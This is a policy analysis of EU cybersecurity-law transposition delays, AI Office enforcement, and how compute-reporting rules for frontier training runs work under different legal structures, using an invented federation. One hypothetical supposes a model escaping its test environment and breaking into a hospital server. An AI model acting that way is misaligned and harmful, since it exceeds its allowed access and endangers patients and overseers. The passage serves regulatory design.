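Member states had to transpose NIS2 by 17 October 2024. Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania escaped the first round of legal action, in which the other 23 received letters, as the European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024) shows. The Commission then followed its standard procedure for breaches of EU law:

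| Date | Step | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2024 | Letter of formal notice, which opens the case | 23 |
| 7 May 2025 | Reasoned opinion, a final warning with two months to comply | 19 |
| 8 July 2026 | Referral to the Court of Justice with a request for fines | 4 |

Eight countries still had no law transposing NIS2 in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025). Eleven months later, the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court, but not Bulgaria, Luxembourg, Portugal or Sweden, which had been on that list.

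The Dutch Senate had approved the country's NIS2 law the day before the referral, and the law took effect on 15 August 2026 (Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet en Wet weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten treden op 15 augustus in werking* (2026)). Like the government, many companies were late. Two days before the law took effect, only 2,942 of the 8,000 to 10,000 organisations covered had registered (Monterie's *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)* (2026)), and a regulator cannot easily inspect companies it does not know it is responsible for.

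France's National Assembly passed its bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64. Deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The bill would raise the number of organisations with stricter cybersecurity duties from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. They would comply gradually, with the end of 2028 as the target (Musset, 2026, in *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*). Some French organisations might therefore meet the standard more than four years after the EU's deadline.

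The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reported that Ireland's minister expected to complete transposition of NIS2 by the end of 2026. Spain's prospects are worse because its parliament has been dissolved. Only bills from regional parliaments and citizens' initiatives survived, according to Europa Press' *Los 'deberes' del próximo Congreso* (2026), so a government bill to transpose NIS2 would have to start again.

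### Why the procedure works slowly

The Commission waited more than a year after its final warning before going to court, and a judgment usually takes much longer. The possible fines are also small for a national government. Ireland faces a lump sum of €2.8 million plus daily penalties (The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026)), and the lump sum is less than a third of what a single large company could owe for breaching the directive. Governments rarely pay even these fines. The Record notes that they generally pass the missing law while the case is under way, and the Commission then withdraws the case.

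The threat does work eventually, as the number of countries facing action fell from 23 to four in under 20 months. Australia, by contrast, has no court that could make Victoria adopt the model safety Act. But an EU government can still delay for about two years with almost no consequences.

The Commission has had similar trouble with laws other than NIS2. In April 2026 it referred seven countries to the Court of Justice over a companion directive on the physical resilience of critical services (Agence Europe, *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*). In September it sent letters to 18 countries that had missed a deadline for electricity market rules (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026).

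### How one late country affects the others

Under NIS2, a cloud or data centre company generally answers to the country where it has its main EU establishment, usually the country where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. This spares companies from dealing with 27 regulators, but one country's delay can affect sites across the EU.

A cloud company that makes those decisions in Dublin and runs a data centre in Frankfurt falls under Irish jurisdiction. Germany has transposed NIS2, but its regulator would normally need a request from its Irish counterpart before it could act. Ireland's older cybersecurity rules still cover cloud providers, but they're lighter than those in NIS2. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so this gap could affect a considerable share of Europe's cloud computing.

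The Commission tried to keep the technical standards uniform. In October 2024 it issued detailed security rules for cloud and data centre providers as a regulation, which needs no transposition. For example, a provider must report an incident in which someone compromises physical access to a data centre. However, the rules only spell out duties that come from the directive, so a company in a country without a transposing law could argue that it had no such duties.

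Because NIS2 sets a minimum and parliaments may add stricter duties, national laws can also diverge after every country has acted, as Australia's safety Acts did. Stuart Davey, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *NIS2*, said the lack of national laws was hampering businesses' efforts to comply. A company can prepare for the directive's general requirements, but it can't know the details of a national law that has not been passed.

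### Energy reporting by data centres

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, also requires the owner or operator of a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report every year on the site's size, energy and water use, waste heat and renewable supply. That much power is enough for only a few hundred AI chips, so the rule covers practically any site that matters for frontier training. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

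Most of the others did not report at first. The response rate for the first round, in 2024, was about 36%, according to the Commission's initial technical assessment. The directive leaves enforcement to member states, and many were still deciding who would check the reports and what the penalty would be. Member states can also set stricter rules than the directive does. Germany's 2023 statute set its own reporting threshold at 300 kilowatts, so an operator with a 400-kilowatt site had to report there but might not have had to in a neighbouring country.

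Like the disclosure rules proposed in Australia, the reports could help a compute regulator find data centres but not identify their customers. The Commission publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential. The AI Office could compare a developer's compute figures with the energy use of the data centre it rented, but only if the developer was the main customer there and the office could obtain the data centre's confidential figures.

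### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, mainly to get more data centres built. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits for efficient sites. It also wants to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. The law does not yet bind any operator. Parliament and the Council would both have to approve it first, a process that took more than three years for the AI Act.

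A law of this kind could still be a convenient place for operator duties. It could require data centres that want a faster permit to keep records of customers' large training runs and show them to the AI Office. As with a funding condition in Canada, a company could avoid the duty by refusing the benefit. A duty on all large operators would be more reliable. The EU could probably base it on its power to regulate the internal market, because different national reporting rules would make it harder to sell computing across borders.

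Site duties are harder because member states control land use and choose their own energy sources. If the EU legislated on land use under its environmental power, every government in the Council would normally have to agree. Queensland had no veto when it objected to losing its choice of energy, but an EU member state in the same position might have one.

### Speed and uniformity compared

The final stages of negotiation took about as long for the AI Act as for NIS2. Their timelines diverged after adoption because only NIS2 needed action by national parliaments.

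| Measure | AI Act's model rules | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement to adopted text | 6 months | 7 months |
| Adopted text to planned start | 14 months | 22 months |
| First country to last | Same day everywhere | Unfinished more than two years after the deadline |
| Time to amend | Under 9 months for the 2026 changes | An EU amendment, then new laws in member states |
| Who enforces | The Commission | National authorities |

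The AI Act still took time to become enforceable. The Commission could not enforce the model rules until a year after they began, 32 months after the political agreement of December 2023. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre would grow about 24-fold in that time. But lawmakers had chosen the delay and published it in advance, so every developer knew its deadline. Under NIS2, by contrast, each country's start date depended on elections, parliamentary timetables and how much the government cared about the subject.

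Courts interpret EU law, including directives, more uniformly than they interpret the laws in Australia's mirror scheme. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds courts in all 27 countries. But the Court of Justice cannot do much when a country lacks inspectors to enforce the law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has been a regulation with a single text since 2018, but national authorities enforce it, and critics have complained for years that the Irish authority was too slow in cases against the technology companies based there. Choosing a regulation made the GDPR's text uniform, but uniform enforcement of the AI Act's model rules came from a separate decision to give the Commission exclusive powers.

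### Can the AI Office do the job?

Central enforcement depends on the capacity of the AI Office. The Office has reported having more than 125 staff, but they also work on research, innovation and international policy, and only some of them can evaluate a frontier model. They have to assess answers from more than 30 providers, including several companies that can pay a single researcher more than the EU pays a whole team.

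Dividing the work among 27 national authorities would make the shortage worse, as a mirror law would in Australia. The Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. These arrangements could help if the AI Office uses them, but so far the office has depended heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, 高 reported. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

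Independence is a harder problem because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment and negotiates on trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The US government has repeatedly criticised EU penalties on American technology companies, so a commissioner might hesitate to approve a large fine during trade talks. The Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently but leaves the most important enforcement decisions to the Commission, a political body.

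The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Those courts protect companies well against an overzealous Commission but offer much less protection against a timid one, because an outsider can rarely force the Commission to open a case. The EU could move the AI Office's enforcement staff into a separate agency, as it has done for banking supervision at the European Central Bank, but that would require new legislation. In the meantime, Parliament could ask the Commission to publish how many incident reports it receives, how many models it evaluates and why it closes cases, which would at least make inaction easier to see.

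## One large training run tested under each route

Australia's workplace safety laws and the EU's AI Act differ in subject, budget and politics as well as in legal form, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how each form would work for compute. Applying each route to the same training run makes the comparison more direct. This illustration uses an invented federation and invented companies, and a real constitution could change any of the results.

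### The run and the first draft of the rule

Tern Labs, a developer with offices in Birch, plans to train one model on chips rented from Quarry Cloud. Half the training will take place at Quarry Cloud's data centre in Alder and half at its data centre in Cedar. Cedar Power, which Cedar's government owns, supplies electricity to the Cedar site.

Ministers want advance notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a report within 72 hours of any serious incident during such a run. Their first draft makes the data centre's operator responsible for both. If a state enacts the draft, only operations performed in that state count towards the threshold, whereas a national law would count operations everywhere it applies.

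The federation's constitution resembles Australia's. The national parliament can regulate companies, national courts hear only cases under national law, and a state cannot by itself give national officers coercive duties.

The ministers also have to decide when the notice is due. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends requiring it when a developer commits its chips, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then the developer can state how many chips it will use, how efficiently they should run and when training should end. A notice three to twelve months ahead would give the regulator more time, but the compute estimate would be very uncertain. The ministers follow the recommendation, although two weeks is too short for a regulator to do much more than ask questions.

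### How many chips the run needs

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) uses the formula for training compute given at the start. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed (40% utilisation) for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips

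These chips draw about 46 MW, at 1.4 kilowatts each including overhead. If Tern split them evenly between two sites, each site would draw 23 MW. Tern could also train at one site for 180 days with half as many chips, which would also draw 23 MW. Either plan would keep every site below a 30 MW threshold, such as the tier in Australia's proposed standards.

With a current chip, Tern would not need to split the run. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fits 40,000 such chips into a 100 MW data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each.

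| Chip and number format | Peak speed, trillion operations a second | Chips for a 90-day run | Power at one site | Power per site if split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 32,500 | 46 MW | 23 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 8,000 | 20 MW | 10 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 1,800 | 4.6 MW | 2.3 MW |

The power figures for Rubin assume NVIDIA's power management, which allows up to 40% more chips in the same power budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. Without it, each chip would account for about 3.5 kW and the 16-bit run would draw 28 MW, still below the threshold.

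The last row matters because the Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same approach. Chips work much faster in 8-bit formats, so a developer using them can reach 10²⁶ operations with far less equipment. The run might not achieve 40% utilisation, but even at 20% it would need only about 9 MW.

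A 30 MW threshold could therefore miss runs much larger than Tern's. A site just below it could hold almost 12,000 Rubin chips, which at 40% utilisation in an 8-bit format would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is more than the 5 × 10²⁶ implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Ministers could lower the threshold to 5 MW, but they would then regulate many data centres unrelated to frontier AI. A threshold in megawatts is reasonable for protecting the grid but a poor way to identify training runs, so the rest of the exercise omits it.

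### How far apart the sites can be

Developers can already train a model at several sites. The usual method gives each site a copy of the model and a share of every batch of data. After each batch, the sites exchange the adjustments they have calculated and update their copies together. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings in this way, and NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained by one company at several sites.

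Much larger networks look feasible. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. It estimated that the distance would add at most 5% to training time and the network less than 1% to construction costs. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because a network has more points of failure and needs permits in more places.

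Newer methods need much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can largely provide. The model was small by frontier standards, so the test does not prove that the method would work as well for the largest models.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training runs over ordinary internet connections are growing about 20-fold a year, but that their developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. This weakens the objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to a critic called Mueller, that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing. Tern's run takes place in two large buildings under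 one contract with one cloud company, so a regulator could find it from that contract without controlling anyone else's computers.

### The run under five routes

The table applies the first draft under each route. The courts column shows where a regulator would have to sue if someone broke the rule.

| Route | Who must report | Who can inspect | Which court | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
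| Template law, with Cedar outside | No one | Alder's inspectors, in Alder only | Alder's | The whole run |
| Mirror laws, with a higher threshold in Cedar | No one | Each state's inspectors, in their own state | Each state's own | The whole run |
| Referral, which Cedar refuses | Quarry, if the Act also uses the power over companies | National inspectors | National | Cedar's public bodies that own chips |
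| Direct national law, with a state university as developer | Quarry | National inspectors, at Quarry's sites | National | Incidents only the university knows about, and runs on its own chips |
| Backstop, in force only in Cedar | No one | Alder's inspectors in Alder, national ones in Cedar | Alder's in Alder, national in Cedar | The whole run |

**Template law.** Alder and Birch apply the same text, but in Alder "this jurisdiction" means Alder. Quarry performs 5 × 10²⁵ operations there, half the threshold, so it does not have to report the run. Cedar has no rule. Alder's inspectors might suspect that the other half of the run was in Cedar, but they could not enter the Cedar site or demand Cedar Power's meter readings. If Tern had used only the Alder site, Quarry would have had to report the run.

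**Mirror laws.** Suppose Alder and Birch set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while Cedar chooses 3 × 10²⁶ to attract investment. All three states have a rule, inspectors and a competent court, but half the run is below the threshold in both Alder and Cedar. Every state that joins widens the loophole, because an operator can split a run among the states and stay within each one's threshold. With sites in all three, it could carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of Grok 4's, without telling anyone.

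Under the referral route, the result depends on whether the national Act also uses the national power over companies. If the Act relies only on the referrals from Alder and Birch, it does not apply in Cedar, and Quarry again has nothing to report. If it also uses the companies power, it covers both of Quarry's sites and the whole run counts. Cedar Power sells electricity, so it probably counts as a company too, and would have to produce its meter readings under a duty that applied to all suppliers. But a Cedar government department that ran its own chips could remain outside the Act.

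**Direct national law.** Suppose a state university in Cedar replaces Tern as the developer. Quarry is still a company, so it must give notice of the run whoever the customer is. Incidents are harder to cover. If the model escaped its test environment and broke into a hospital's server, Quarry might notice unusual traffic, but only the university's researchers would know what the model had done.

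The national parliament could make the university report the incident if the university traded enough to count as a company. An Australian court held in *Quickenden v O'Connor* (2001) that the University of Western Australia did. A university funded almost entirely by state grants would have a stronger argument for exemption. If that university also bought its own 8,000 Rubin chips, it could train the model without involving any operator that had to report.

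**Backstop.** This route assumes that the national parliament can also set minimum standards, as Canada's did for carbon prices. Alder has its own approved rule, and the national rule applies in Cedar because Cedar has none. Both sites are regulated, but only half the run counts under each rule. Enforcement would be awkward even if each half passed its threshold. Alder's inspectors would sue over one half in Alder's court, national inspectors would sue over the other in the national court, and the two judges might disagree about whether the halves were a single run.

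### Counting the whole run

The most important fix is to count all the computing used to build a model, at any site and over any period, including computing by the developer's affiliates and contractors. The run would then total 10²⁶ operations under Alder's law, and Quarry would have to report it even if Cedar stayed outside the template. Both regulators would receive a report under the backstop. Training for 180 days would no longer help Tern, because the total would be the same.

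The repair would not fully solve the problem with mirror laws, because Tern could move the whole run to Cedar, where 10²⁶ operations would still be below the threshold.

Counting more of the computing also makes the definition more complicated. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the computing used to generate all 100. It does not have to count failed experiments or, when an older model is used to teach the new one (distillation), the older model's training. Tern could train one model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and use it to teach a second that took another 8 × 10²⁵, and neither would reach the threshold. The guidelines also allow an error of 30%, so a developer that estimated 9 × 10²⁵ in good faith might have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁶.

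Ministers could instead prohibit splitting a run to avoid the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this practice to structuring, in which money launderers divide a large payment into smaller ones that banks need not report. But a regulator would have to prove the developer's motive, and the developer could often reply that no single site had enough power. If the rule counts the whole run, the regulator does not have to prove why it was split.

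Quarry can calculate the total because it operates both sites. If Tern rented the Cedar chips from another cloud company, neither operator would know the total.

### Moving the duty to the developer

Tern would know the total no matter how many cloud companies it used, and its staff would probably be the first to understand an incident. Its offices are in Birch, so Birch could require it to report even a run entirely in Cedar. This would close the gap in the mirror laws unless Tern moved its business to Cedar as well.

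The US Commerce Department proposed a duty of this kind in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, developers would have had to report any run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned to start within six months. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, a small burden for companies that can afford frontier training. The rule was never finalised, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA.

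The proposal's definition of a company could include academic institutions, but a definition cannot give a national parliament power it lacks under the constitution. Under the direct national law, moving the duty from Quarry to the state university could mean that nobody had to report the run. The national Act should therefore keep some duty on the operator.

A developer's duty also depends on honest figures. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an estimate of training compute based on chips with one based on the model. The second is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would have used about 10²⁶ operations.

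The comparison can reveal careless or extreme errors, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations and reported 9 × 10²⁵ might pass.

### Letting inspectors work across state borders

Alder's regulator would need evidence from Cedar to check Tern's report. Under mutual recognition, Cedar could let Alder's inspectors enter the Cedar site or send its own inspectors to collect evidence that Alder's courts would accept. Because state officers would be using state powers, the arrangement would avoid the constitutional limits on national officers.

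Cedar would have to pass a law to allow this, so the repair would help least if Cedar had refused to take part. It would work better with mirror laws, where every state already has inspectors. The quality of the evidence would depend on the state that collected it, and an inspector who knew little about AI hardware could miss a hidden cluster. Sharing would also give more officials access to confidential details about how the model was protected, which could help someone steal it.

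### Making operators report large customers

The operator's remaining duty could be simpler than in the first draft. Quarry would report which customers had used large amounts of computing, and would not have to decide whether those customers were training a model. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing.

The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could help those customers train large AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reported that the department thought many of these companies already collected the required information. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know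 Your Customer & Other Requirements*, warned that the rule could be burdensome, partly because its definition of cloud services covered businesses such as content delivery networks. A duty limited to companies that rent out AI chips would avoid most of that problem.

The threshold should measure a customer's total use rather than the speed of a cluster. The department's September 2024 proposal kept the executive order's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, which would miss Tern's run. The chips that each Quarry site would use for the run, about 16,000 H100s, have a combined peak speed of only 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

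Suppose operators instead had to report any customer whose chips had performed about 10²⁵ operations within a year. Tern would pass that level after nine days, and if no report arrived, the regulator could ask why. To avoid being reported, Tern would have to spread the run over more than ten cloud companies, which would be possible but expensive and hard to coordinate.

This duty burdens the regulator too. Many large customers would be running finished models for their users, so officials would have to sort through reports about companies that were not training anything. They would also need to know who owned each customer, because Tern could otherwise split its chip rentals among several subsidiaries.

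The hardest case is still the state university with its own chips, because there is no cloud company to report the training run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales. A national parliament could impose that duty on the seller even if Cedar objected. If the seller reported that the university had bought 8,000 chips, the regulator would know where to look, but national inspectors might still need Cedar's permission to find out what the university was training.
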